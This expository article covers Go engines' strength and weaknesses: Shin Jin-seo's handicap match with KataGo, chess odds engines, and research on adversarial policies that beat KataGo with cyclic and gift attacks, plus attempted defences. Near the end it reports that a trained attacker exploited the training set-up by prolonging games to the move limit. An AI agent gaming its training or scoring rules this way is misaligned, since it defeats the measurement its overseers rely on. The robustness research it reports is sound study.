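The head start measures the difference in strength only if the weaker player wins by sound play, losing part of the head start but keeping the rest. A win that depends on a flaw in the engine is poor evidence of general strength. For example, an amateur once gave KataGo nine stones and beat it with a cyclic attack, but this does not mean he was nine stones stronger.

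Some wins reflect both good play by the human and mistakes by the engine. In December 2019 Lee Sedol took two stones against HanDol, a South Korean engine, and won. The Korea Times (2019) reported that commentators credited his unusually defensive strategy but also noticed some unusual mistakes by HanDol. Lee lost the second game, which he played without a handicap, and the third, in which he again had two stones.

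### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, played three games against KataGo in Seoul, with a two-stone head start in each. KataGo also received only half a point of compensation for moving second, instead of the usual 7.5. The American Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz, in an interview in *go lives*, that Shin's total advantage was 18 to 18.5 points, with about 7 from the reduced compensation and about 11 from the extra stone. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts it at about 17 points.

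At the start, an engine estimated Shin's chance of winning at 99%, but such estimates assume two equally strong players. Morse says that FineArt, a Chinese engine, wins about 90% of its one-minute-per-move games against professionals who take the same two stones. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), most people in the Go world thought that even one win for Shin would be a success.

Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. According to IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026), it ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards with 96 GB of memory in total. It reportedly used the strongest network available.

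In game 1, on 17 July, KataGo approached one of Shin's corners from an unusual distance on its first or second turn. According to Morse, Shin took this as a sign that KataGo would play to exploit him instead of playing the best moves. He defended too much, then tried to make up for it by starting a fight in the centre. His estimated winning chance began to fall after move 70, and by move 102 KataGo was ahead. Shin resigned after 245 moves.

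Two days later Shin steered the game into a very long joseki, a standard corner sequence that players learn in advance. It lasted until move 53 and filled almost a quarter of the board, and his estimated winning chance was still 99%. KataGo then attacked repeatedly, and by move 160 Shin's lead had shrunk to 6 points. He cut off some white stones in the centre, which raised his lead to 8 points but lowered his estimated winning chance to 98% because the position had become more complicated. KataGo's counterattack lowered it to 89%, and Shin said afterwards that for a while he had expected to lose. He found the right sequence and won by 4.5 points.

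Game 3, on 21 July, was much quieter. Shin attacked at move 80, built a large area of influence from the top of the board to the centre, and turned it into territory. He won by 11.5 points. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) attributes the win to his strategy of taking territory and avoiding fights.

| Game | Result | Moves | Points lost from a lead of 18.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Shin resigned | 245 | All of them |
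| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 | 290 | 14 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 | 221 | 7 |

羊城晚报 gives the length of game 2 as 299 moves, but 한 (2026), in *신진서, AI 카타고에 2점 접바둑 승리, 기신전 승부 원점...카타고 첫 패*, 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, and IT之家 all give 290. The higher number is probably a mistake. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* exaggerates the match's importance by calling Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, although amateurs had already done so without any head start. He was the first professional to beat it in an official game with a two-stone head start.

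Three games are too few to measure the gap between Shin and KataGo precisely. A player with a 10% chance of winning each game, like FineArt's usual opponents, would win at least two of three only about 3% of the time, so Shin's chance per game was probably higher than 10% under these conditions. But a player with a 30% chance would do it more than one time in five, so the match doesn't establish that two stones make Shin and KataGo equal.

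The winning margins are also a rough guide. Morse points out that Shin lost only about 7 points in game 3, roughly the advantage of moving first without compensation, so on paper he could have stayed close in an even game without compensation. Morse doesn't believe he could have in practice, because a player with a comfortable lead can choose safe moves, while one with hardly any lead has to contest more of the board. Shin considers KataGo unbeatable on even terms, according to Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*.

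### How Shin protected his lead

Long joseki help the player who is ahead because they use up space without requiring new decisions. Shin had studied this one with engines and knew the answers. If he lost nothing during those 53 moves, he lost his 14 points over the 118 or so moves he made afterwards, an average of 0.12 points each. At that rate, he would have lost another 3 points if he had needed to work out his 26 or so corner moves at the board, and he won by only 4.5.

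A human in KataGo's position might have left the sequence early, even with a slightly worse move, to keep more of the board open. Morse's explanation is that KataGo cannot represent that its opponent has memorised a line, so it treats the corner as a hard fight that the opponent could easily get wrong. A simpler explanation is that KataGo rated every move of the sequence as about the best available. Either way, Shin used his knowledge of KataGo, but his moves would have been good against any strong player.

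It is less clear why fights are so dangerous for humans. The usual explanation is that engines calculate better. Morse thinks that Shin was the better calculator in this match, and that KataGo's advantage was in judging the resulting positions. Shin might see that two lines both leave him ahead, perhaps one by 7 points and the other by 9, but be unable to tell which is better. This is one teacher's opinion, and the collapse in game 1 fits either explanation, since a fight requires both calculation and judgement.

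Fights also put psychological pressure on the human. According to 羊城晚报, when an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponent is almost certain that the engine has an answer ready. A player who believes this may miss a real chance, as Kasparov's resignation in 1997 suggests.

Studying engine moves doesn't necessarily help. Shin said after the match that he had previously copied AI moves, which led to heavy fighting and easy losses. The best move for a player who will follow it up perfectly can be a poor choice for someone who won't. With an 18-point lead, he could give up a point or two for a position he understood and still be well ahead.

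### How much the conditions helped him

The time limits clearly favoured Shin, but KataGo was still far stronger than any human in even games. One unofficial estimate is that this hardware allows more than 100,000 visits in 20 seconds. Even a tenth of that would be well above the 128 visits at which an older version of KataGo had passed human level.

The ban on calculating during Shin's turns took away more of KataGo's computing time than the 20-second limit might suggest. Game 2 took about 4 hours and 50 minutes. If KataGo used its full 20 seconds on each of its 145 moves, it used 48 minutes in total, and Shin averaged about 100 seconds per move. Without the ban, KataGo could have had up to six times as much computing time. At the rate Wang and colleagues estimated for an older network, this would add about 370 rating points. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some of the extra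 search would go to moves Shin didn't play and longer searches bring diminishing returns. The estimate also measures gains against other engines, and these may not be worth many points of territory against a human who keeps the position quiet.

KataGo's training for even games may matter more. In ordinary self-play, both sides are equally strong, so the engine learns moves that work against good replies. Suppose a trap loses 2 points if the opponent answers correctly and gains 10 otherwise. It loses an average of 1.9 points against a copy of the engine that answers wrongly 1% of the time, but gains an average of 1 point against a human who does so 25% of the time. An engine that is behind needs traps like this, but one trained only on even games will usually avoid them. Shin said, "AI's weakness is that it is too perfect," and explained that it doesn't take long shots when it is losing.

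KataGo has a mode for handicap games. Its developers trained it by having a version with many visits play a version with few, so that the stronger side learned which risks work against a weaker opponent. Morse at first thought this mode caused the strange opening in game 1. But he also says some of the handicap features were reduced for the match, and he thinks this is probably why Shin could win game 3 by so much. By comparison, professionals who beat FineArt with two stones usually win by half a point to 3.5 points.

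### Piece odds in chess

Engines trained for odds games have already changed how large a head start grandmasters need in chess. In 2016 Hikaru Nakamura played four games against Komodo with small advantages. Komodo gave up a pawn in two games and a rook for a knight in another, and all three were drawn. In the last game Nakamura had several free moves at the start instead, and he lost. Four years later Komodo started without a knight against grandmaster David Smerdon, who won 5–1, so a knight seemed to be more than enough.

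A player who is a knight ahead has the simple plan of exchanging pieces. The usual scale counts a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, so each side normally starts with 39 points, not counting the king. An engine playing without one of its knights has 36 against 39. If the queens and all the rooks are exchanged, it has 17 against 20, and it has also lost the pieces best suited to an attack. Each exchange makes the extra knight more important and leaves the player fewer ways to go wrong.

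Conventional engines often made this plan easier to carry out. They assume perfect replies, so when they are a knight down they rate every continuation as lost and have little basis for choosing the one that a human would find hardest. Developers have since trained versions of Leela Chess Zero (Leela) to play from such positions against imperfect opponents. These versions avoid exchanges and set traps, sometimes with moves that lose to one precise reply several moves deep. They now beat grandmasters in fast games at knight odds. Public versions on Lichess give odds of a rook or even a queen, and can be difficult for masters to play against in blitz.

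Thinking time matters because most of these traps have a refutation, and a player with two minutes to think is more likely to find it than one with five seconds. An extra knight is therefore a much bigger advantage in a slow game than in blitz. Most games against the Leela versions are casual online games, so they are hard to compare with Shin's match, in which he had five hours. But they show that an engine can overcome a larger head start by learning to play against weaker opponents, without becoming better in even games.

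### When a lead makes up for a gap in skill

A head start makes up for a gap in skill if the game ends before the weaker player has lost the whole lead. With an 18.5-point lead and about 120 decisions to make, a Go player can lose an average of 0.15 points per move and still win. On this view, Shin didn't need to match KataGo anywhere on the board. He lost about 0.12 points per move after the joseki in game 2 and 0.06 over all of game 3.

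The argument is weak because it treats losses as small and steady, when one wrong move in a fight can kill a large group and lose more points than the entire lead. If each big fight carries a 20% risk of such a loss, a player survives one fight 80% of the time but three fights only 51% of the time. The average loss on quiet moves then hardly matters. Shin had the same two stones in all three games, and he lost the one in which he started a major fight early.

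The head start is enough only while the weaker side can keep the position simple, and the stronger side can make that harder. KataGo did little to prevent it in game 3, whereas the Leela odds versions are trained to keep chess positions complicated. If KataGo used its handicap mode fully, Shin might need a larger head start for a fair game, just as a knight is no longer enough for many grandmasters in blitz.

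The sponsors hope to repeat the match every year against a stronger set-up. According to Morse, the next one may again have two stones, but with handicap mode on and KataGo allowed to calculate during its opponent's turns. If the organisers make both changes at once and Shin loses, it will be hard to tell which change caused the loss.

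## How amateurs beat KataGo with a strategy found by another program

Shin Jin-seo needed a head start because he was trying to beat KataGo by playing well. Amateurs have beaten it on even terms by leading it into a kind of position it badly misjudges. They learned how from a program that Wang and colleagues trained in 2022 and 2023 solely to beat KataGo.

### Exploitability and non-transitivity

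The program that found the strategy is an adversarial policy, meaning it was trained to make one particular opponent (the victim) blunder. Earlier adversarial policies had beaten simulated robots whose skills were below human level. KataGo looked like a much harder target because it was far stronger than any human and had learned a game in which the opponent is always trying to win.

The results of an adversarial policy put a lower limit on the victim's exploitability. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give the formula. If a player uses strategy π with colour i, the most it can lose compared with perfect play is

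δᵢ = vᵢ* − vᵢ(π, b(π))

where vᵢ* is the score that colour i gets when both sides play perfectly, b(π) is the counter-strategy that holds π to its lowest score, and vᵢ(π, b(π)) is that lowest score. Exploitability is the average of δ over the two colours.

Go has no draws when the second player's compensation includes half a point, so the same colour always wins when both sides play perfectly. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, each perfect player averages 0.5 over the two colours. KataGo with 4,096 visits won 27 of 1,000 games against the strongest adversary, an average of 0.027. If each side played Black equally often, KataGo's exploitability (how far its average falls below 0.5 against the best possible opponent) is at least 0.473, out of a maximum of 0.5.

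We learn little from this number alone. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player who loses to one clever line is exactly as exploitable as a player who always resigns. They suggest also looking at how much training it takes to find the exploit. A weakness matters more if it takes little training to find, so Wang and colleagues compare how much training the adversary and KataGo each needed.

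The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so the researchers also had to show that it wasn't simply a better Go engine. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team then let the public play against it for a month on the Go server KGS. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade.

No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. KataGo's estimated rating was already about 4500 with 512 visits. The adversary scored 97.3% against an opponent of that strength, so it should have a rating above 5100, yet it lost to a novice. Some researchers had argued that games such as Go become more transitive as the players get stronger. That may be true when all the players are trying to play well, which an adversary doesn't have to do.

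### How the researchers trained the adversary

The project began with a position that one of the researchers built by hand. Black has several separate columns of stones and can win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two columns, Black connects those two, and otherwise Black connects any two that are still separate. When KataGo played both sides, Black still lost 40% of the games. But players couldn't count on reaching this position in a real game, so the researchers set out to train a program that could win from an empty board.

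The adversary's opponent was a frozen copy of KataGo, which didn't learn during the attack. Like anyone who can run an engine, the adversary could query the copy's network about any position, but it couldn't read the network's weights.

The adversary trained much as KataGo does, except that it played against KataGo instead of against itself. It learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

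The researchers also changed the adversary's search so that it predicts its opponent's replies with KataGo's policy network. An ordinary engine uses its own network, which works in self-play because the opponent is a copy. Suppose a trap wins if the opponent ignores it and loses otherwise, and the adversary's own network would answer it 95% of the time but KataGo's only 3%. An ordinary search would give the trap a 5% chance of success, while the modified search would give it 97%.

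This search treats the victim as if it played without searching. A more exact version runs the victim's full search for every predicted reply. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, that could take almost 2.5 million evaluations per move, so the researchers mostly used the simpler version.

The adversary's network started with random numbers and would have lost almost every game against a full-strength KataGo, so it first played an early, weak version. It moved on to the next version whenever it won more than half its games. After 11 versions, all playing without search, the researchers kept the final version as the opponent and gradually raised its visits to as many as 131,072. The adversary had to win 75% of its games before each increase. It could learn from lost games too, because KataGo's training method also teaches a network to predict details such as who will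 own each point.

### The passing attack

The first successful adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The adversary takes one corner and leaves a few stones scattered over the rest of the board, where KataGo could easily capture them. KataGo passes, and the adversary passes too, which ends the game.

KataGo would win overwhelmingly under human rules. But the researchers used a version of the Tromp–Taylor rules that removes stones only if Benson's algorithm proves they are dead. An empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. The adversary's scattered stones touch KataGo's large area, so that area counts for nobody, while the adversary's corner counts in full.

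In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when it was about to lose by an average of 86.

Timbers and colleagues had found a similar weakness in a copy of AlphaZero. Its policy network gave passing such a low probability that the search hardly considered it until the end of the game, when the value network wrongly rated passing as a certain win. They guessed that self-play had seldom produced such boards.

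When Wang and colleagues published the attack, some Go players objected that it worked only under computer rules. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) replies that KataGo has no built-in knowledge of how humans end a game. It had trained under these rules at least as often as under any others, and the researchers had turned off the options that make it pass more like a human. The error was therefore real, but it was shallow, because the attack failed against KataGo with 32 visits, a setting at which it plays far below superhuman strength.

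The researchers blocked the attack with a few lines of code that prevent KataGo from passing while it still has useful moves. The adversary then lost every game. The researchers trained a new adversary against the patched engine, and it found a much more serious weakness.

### The cyclic attack

The new adversary gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures all of it. An expert on the team annotated a game the adversary played as White against the patched KataGo with 1,600 visits.

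White's opening moves were poor, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 90%. On move 20 White began to build a small square of stones that soon looked dead. Elsewhere White stayed close to the edges and left the centre to KataGo. The expert suspects that this made White's later moves in the centre look harmless, since KataGo was so strong there that it could safely ignore several of them.

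At move 74 White began using the dead-looking stones. KataGo's stones around them had joined up into a ring, and White surrounded the ring from outside over more than 100 moves. KataGo was far ahead on the rest of the board and could have saved the ring with one move that someone who had played for only a few months might have found. It played elsewhere, and White's move 189 made the capture unavoidable. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo couldn't make up the loss.

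The researchers hadn't told the adversary to look for rings. About 40% of the way through training, it was winning with large groups that were short of liberties, and most of these weren't rings. Rings became its usual method somewhat later, and it didn't consistently beat KataGo with search turned on until near the end of training.

| KataGo's setting | Adversary's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
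| No search, patched | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% |
| No search, unpatched | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits, patched | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits, unpatched | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits, unpatched | 41 of 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits, unpatched | 36 of 50 | 72% |

The adversary had 600 visits per move in all these games. It did at least as well without the patch, so the patch didn't cause the weakness. (The patch did create a smaller one. In some positions whoever moves next loses stones, and an engine that may not pass has to move. Another adversary learned to exploit this.)

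The results with 1 million and 10 million visits come from only 50 games each. At 10 million visits, the attacking program's true win rate could be from about 58% to 84%. The drop from 82% at 1 million visits to 72% at 10 million could therefore be luck, but the drop from 97% is too large for that. At 10 million visits KataGo needs more than an hour per move even on expensive home hardware, so this much search is not a practical defence.

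*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, has sample games from these matches. At 10 million visits, the adversary won six of the sample games by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost two, by 127.5 and 282.5 points. The adversary gives up so much of the board to set its trap that it has almost nothing left if KataGo escapes.

Training the adversary would have taken a single V100, a graphics processor made for data centres, about 2,200 days, or six years. This is 14% of the researchers' minimum estimate for KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of that estimate, already won 94% of its games against the patched engine with 4,096 visits. Most of the computation went into the victim's long searches late in training. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% of the number in KataGo's training.

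An early, much weaker version of KataGo resisted the attack better than the final one. The team's expert noticed that when it was ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save its ring. The stronger versions had learned not to make such moves.

### Why searching longer helps so little

As with fortresses in chess, a longer search mostly reaches more positions that the engine misjudges. KataGo's value network rates the ring of stones as safe until just before its capture, so the search finds the danger only in the few lines that continue that far.

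To measure how much search KataGo would need, the researchers took ten games that it had lost with 1,600 visits and picked the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten positions. But these games were against an earlier adversary that had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits.

The final adversary sets deeper traps. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to save the game came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games with fewer visits. The researchers also chose five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits and let it search each one with 1 billion visits, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

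The adversary also makes mistakes. In all ten of its losses that the expert examined, it got KataGo to form a ring, or nearly one. In four, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it let KataGo escape. In some of these four games, it had assumed that KataGo would play without search and overlook the danger.

### What goes wrong in the network

In a typical lost game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% most of the time, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. To test whether the ring itself was responsible, the researchers built pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, which completed the ring in one position and broke it in the other. The change hardly affected the score and left the liberties and the best move the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

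The researchers then compared the network's activations for such pairs, layer by layer. Layer 26 has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board. Two or three of these channels differed over the entire board. The same channels had changed most in a later KataGo trained on ring positions. The difference disappeared when the ring was already broken in both positions of a pair. This is good evidence that these channels respond to rings. But the error may begin earlier, since the two versions of KataGo already differed noticeably around layers 16 to 21.

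Wu, KataGo's creator, attributes the error to how the network may count liberties. Each layer of KataGo's convolutional network mostly combines information from neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, the network could pass a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties on the way. This gives the right answer for a group with ends, but in a ring the total never reaches an end, so the network may count the same liberties repeatedly.

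Suppose a ring has 4 liberties and the stones surrounding it have 7. If neither side has eyes, the ring loses the race to capture. But counting around the ring three times would give 12 liberties, and the ring would look safe. Programmers make the same mistake when their code explores a network of connected points without marking the ones already visited. Such code works on tree-shaped networks but fails on networks with loops.

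Self-play did little to teach KataGo a better method. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one in 1,000 games. In professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years.

Wu said in 2023 that he was more than 70% confident in the general idea. KataGo's error usually disappears when someone breaks the ring, even if the stones inside remain surrounded, which supports the idea. However, KataGo's network receives liberty counts from ordinary code as part of its input, so a simple miscount can't be the whole explanation. The network may instead miscount eyes, or liberties that a group could gain later. Wu's account in *Ars Technica article about go*, a thread on a Go forum, covers eyes as well as liberties.

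Players usually judge whether an eye is real by counting how many of the points diagonal to it the opponent controls. This rule can fail when a group forms a ring. In a ring called a two-headed dragon, two eyes that look false by the rule can keep the whole group alive. Wu describes this in a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, and says that nobody is entirely sure why networks misjudge rings.

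Other engines have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both playing at superhuman strength. These rates are low, but professionals almost never beat these engines, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than its actual opponent's. Wu also tested both engines and a third, MiniGo, by hand on ring positions, and all three misjudged them badly.

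All these engines use convolutional networks, which fits Wu's explanation, but they also learned by self-play. To separate these two possible causes, Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained a Go engine with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). It also lost to cyclic attacks, so convolution can't be the only cause. The researchers now suspect self-play.

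### Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack himself. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post about the research, rates him at about amateur 6-dan and compares this to an international master in chess. He played without computer help.

On KGS he played 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot unconnected with his team and the strongest bot available there. He won 14 of them, or 93%. In the other game he also captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Because he played only 15 games, his true win rate could be as low as about 68%, which would still be remarkably high against a bot this strong. He then gave the bot head starts of three, five and nine stones and won every time.

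*Human games*, a page on the project's website, also includes one win each against KataGo and Leela Zero, both playing with 100,000 visits. Pelrine won six of nine games in a longer series against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits.

Pelrine played White in the game against KataGo with 100,000 visits. By move 36 he had placed a small group in the upper right for KataGo to surround. By move 95 he had arranged the stones so that KataGo's best move, by ordinary standards, was to fill the last gap in its own ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. The method can therefore work even when each of KataGo's moves toward the ring is reasonable, because the error is in failing to defend the ring later.

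The nine-stone game was a little harder at first, because the bot already had stones around the area where Pelrine wanted his inner group. When he completed his outer ring at move 141, it was full of weak points. The bot could have lived inside it or captured some of the surrounding stones, but it did neither and resigned after losing its own ring.

Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* quotes Pelrine as saying that the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. The LessWrong post gives a recipe:

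1. Build a small group, with barely enough room to live, inside the engine's territory, and let the engine surround it.
2. Loosely surround the engine's stones in turn, so that they can't connect to the rest of the board.
3. Start filling their liberties, even if you seem certain to lose the race to capture. The engine will usually play elsewhere.
4. Answer its threats when you have to, and complete the capture.

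According to the post, most readers couldn't do this, because it takes solid basic skills. The attacker must keep the surrounding stones connected and hold enough of the board for the capture to decide the game. Nobody has measured how strong a player needs to be.

Other players have also succeeded. Gleave and colleagues mention human wins against the engines Sai and FineArt, and a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili appears to have repeated the nine-stone win against several versions of KataGo. In April 2023 Nick Sibicky, a popular Go teacher, demonstrated the attack in a video, according to the MetaFilter post *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023). KataGo's developers have since trained it on ring positions, but new versions of the attack still beat it.

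### What the program found and what people added

People already knew about part of the weakness. A couple of years earlier, Wu had tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero on ring-shaped groups and found that both had a lot of trouble with them, but such positions seemed too rare to matter. The program found a strategy that an opponent can use to create them in almost every game. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and amateurs had used it to practise and analyse games, but apparently nobody had exploited the weakness.

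People missed the attack because it requires giving the opponent most of the board and placing stones that any teacher would call dead. A person was unlikely to keep trying this without some sign that it might work. The adversary started with random moves, so it had no habits to overcome, and it learned which strange moves were worth developing by beating weak early versions of KataGo.

Pelrine then had to work out from game records what the adversary's wins had in common. His understanding carried over to Leela Zero much better than the adversary's skill did. He won six of his nine games against it, while the adversary won 6% of its games. Leela Zero had up to 40,000 visits against the adversary and 4,096 in Pelrine's series, but he also beat it when it had 100,000, so the extra search probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Pelrine could adapt when a different engine replied differently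 because he had learned what was wrong with KataGo's judgement, whereas the adversary had learned which moves KataGo would miss. He also plays far better than the adversary in general, which must have helped.

### Whether KataGo is still superhuman

According to the LessWrong post, Go engines probably aren't superhuman, because a strong amateur can reliably beat the best of them under normal conditions. Its original title made the stronger claim that Go had been "un-solved". Several readers objected to the word because a game is solved only when its result with perfect play is known, and nobody has solved Go on a full-size board.

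One reader made the more serious objection that people had merely carried out what a machine had found, since the strategy came from a training program much like KataGo's own that used up to 14% of KataGo's computing power. The post's author answered that he would prepare for a game against Magnus Carlsen with a computer, and that if it found a refutation of one of Carlsen's openings, the win would still be his own. The reader thought this became doubtful if the computer could query a simulated Carlsen millions of times. The author replied that nobody can memorise millions of lines, so a player has to learn a general idea and work out how to apply it in new positions, which is what learning chess is anyway.

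The author is right that Pelrine's wins are his own, because no program told him what to play. But Carlsen would study his defeat and avoid the same trap in the next game, while the bots Pelrine faced learned nothing between games. Wu says in Go Magic's interview people usually understand ring-shaped groups soon after someone explains them. A fair comparison would be with a champion who forgets every game as soon as it ends, and no human champion has to play like that.

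Pelrine's results don't measure general strength either. He beat KataGo after giving it nine stones, while Shin took two stones from it. If Pelrine's win measured general strength, Shin would need about eleven stones against him. The attack works against an engine that misjudges rings, but it would fail against a professional, who would defend the ring.

So KataGo remains superhuman in ordinary play. The post's claim is correct only if "superhuman" means that no human can beat it. Two of the people closest to the research now use more careful wording. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, from July 2024, Adam Gleave, who led the research, says his team now calls such engines "typically superhuman". Wu calls them "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

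## Attempts to remove KataGo's weakness

KataGo's developers have been working on its worst-case play since December 2022, when they began training it on ring-shaped groups. Tseng and colleagues tested how well this worked and tried two defences of their own. They had reason to think Go would be an easy case, because an attacker can choose only among legal moves, KataGo is far stronger than any human, and people can easily teach a novice to stop a cyclic attack. But every engine they tested lost to a newly trained attacker.

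### Three tests of robustness

Tseng and colleagues call an engine robust if opponents can hardly exploit it, and they define three properties that researchers can test.

An engine is human-robust if it never loses a game through a blunder that a competent person would avoid. The precise definition uses an imaginary observer who knows everything about the game and can ask a human to take over at any point. The engine fails if there is a moment when the human would consistently and intentionally do much better. The observer picks the moment because a human could do so only by knowing in advance where the engine goes wrong. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits. Go beginners often rush to capture stones that are already dead, which can spoil a cyclic attack by accident, but they drop the habit as they improve.

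Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an attacker that beats the engine at a given rate while using no more computation per move than the engine does. Researchers can only set an upper limit on it, because an undiscovered attack might take less computation to train. For a win rate of 50%, the limit is never higher than the computation used to train the engine, because repeating that training produces an equal opponent.

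Inference-compute robustness is how quickly longer search improves the engine's results against an attacker. The baseline is how quickly longer search improves its results against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If longer search helps much less against the attacker than against the copy, the engine isn't correcting its own mistakes well.

### Training on ring positions

KataGo's developer, Wu, first wrote a set of positions by hand based on the original cyclic attack. KataGo started 0.08% of its self-play games from these positions and learned from the results which groups would survive. Online players then found other kinds of cyclic group, and the share of such games grew to a few tenths of a percent. After this training, KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary.

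The protection didn't extend to new versions of the attack. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against KataGo's May 2023 network, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then continued its training against the December 2023 network, which had trained on rings for a full year. Their attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, although this network needs only about 64 visits to surpass the best humans. The attacker built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had made most other shapes unreliable for the attack.

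In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack to the training. The same attacker then won only 3% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits. The researchers trained a new attacker, which makes KataGo form a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, although it had faced at most 1,024 visits in training. Its results were still improving when the researchers stopped training it. A human expert also carried out this attack by hand against the December 2023 network.

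### The gift attack

Another attack on the December 2023 network, which doesn't use a ring, is called the gift attack because KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games when KataGo had 512 visits, far more visits than KataGo needs to beat any human in ordinary play.

Suppose KataGo is playing White and a single white stone stands beside an empty point. KataGo plays on that point, which makes a group of two stones with one liberty, and Black captures this gift by filling the liberty. White now needs to capture the stone Black just played, but this would restore the board position from before the gift. The rules in these games forbid repeating any earlier board position (positional superko), so White can't recapture, and one of Black's dead groups comes back to life. A human would not offer the gift, which gains White nothing even under rules that allow the recapture.

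KataGo's network receives information about which moves are illegal under superko, but doesn't use it here. In a comment under *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research, Wu reports that the network's predictions for these positions stay the same when he changes the superko rule. That rule affects the right move in only a tiny fraction of positions. Similar shapes occur fairly often in real games, where the moves come in a different order and the gift is harmless. Wu's best guess is that the network has learned to treat the shape as safe and misses the rare case in which it isn't.

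The whole mistake takes only two or three moves, so a longer search finds it more easily than it finds the danger to a ring. After Wu added examples to the training, the attacker lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. He also found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so the training on rings probably didn't cause the problem.

Completely fixing KataGo's weakness to rings would not make it robust, because it is also vulnerable to the gift attack, and there may be further weaknesses of other kinds. The researchers found the gift attack by starting from an early version of the original adversary, which had not yet learned to use rings. An attacker that already wins with rings gains little in training from trying anything else.

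It also learned to exploit the training set-up by prolonging games with repeated captures until they reached the 900-move limit, when the program scored the unfinished board. At one point 59% of games ended this way. The share fell to 22% when the researchers counted such games as losses, and then to zero when they counted them as worse than any ordinary loss.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

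Tseng and colleagues' second defence was to repeatedly find new attacks and train against them. They started from the 2022 version of KataGo that the original adversary had beaten. In each round, they trained the engine against the latest attacker until its results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved engine. During its training, the engine played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, so that it would still play ordinary Go well.

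With 256 visits, the engine soon won more than 95% of its games against each attacker it trained on. It rarely reached 100%, although the attackers played badly by any normal standard. The final engine could beat all eight attackers from its training, but it was about 100 rating points weaker than the original KataGo in ordinary play.

A ninth attacker, trained against the final engine, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine attackers used a ring and differed mainly in the group they placed inside it. One made the group very large, others built it around repeated captures, and the ninth used a small diamond of four stones. The engine had to learn each variation separately, whereas a person who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against all of them by capturing the inner group before the ring is captured.

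The researchers also trained two attackers that had never played earlier versions of the defended engine. One fills the ring with bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between the pairs. A bamboo joint is normally secure, because if the opponent plays in the gap, the owner connects through the point beside it. Eventually the attacker threatens to cut one, and the engine makes the normal connecting move. This fills the ring's last liberty, and the attacker captures the whole ring. The engine could save it by instead capturing one of the many attacking stones with only one liberty left.

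This attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other, which begins by passing several times, fell from 91% to 5%. The defence clearly helped, because the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended KataGo at high visits without such trouble. The two attackers could also win with fewer visits than their opponents. They had 600 in the games above, but with just 64, they and the gift attacker still won 55% to 91% of games against engines with 512. With no search at all, they won 13% to 29%.

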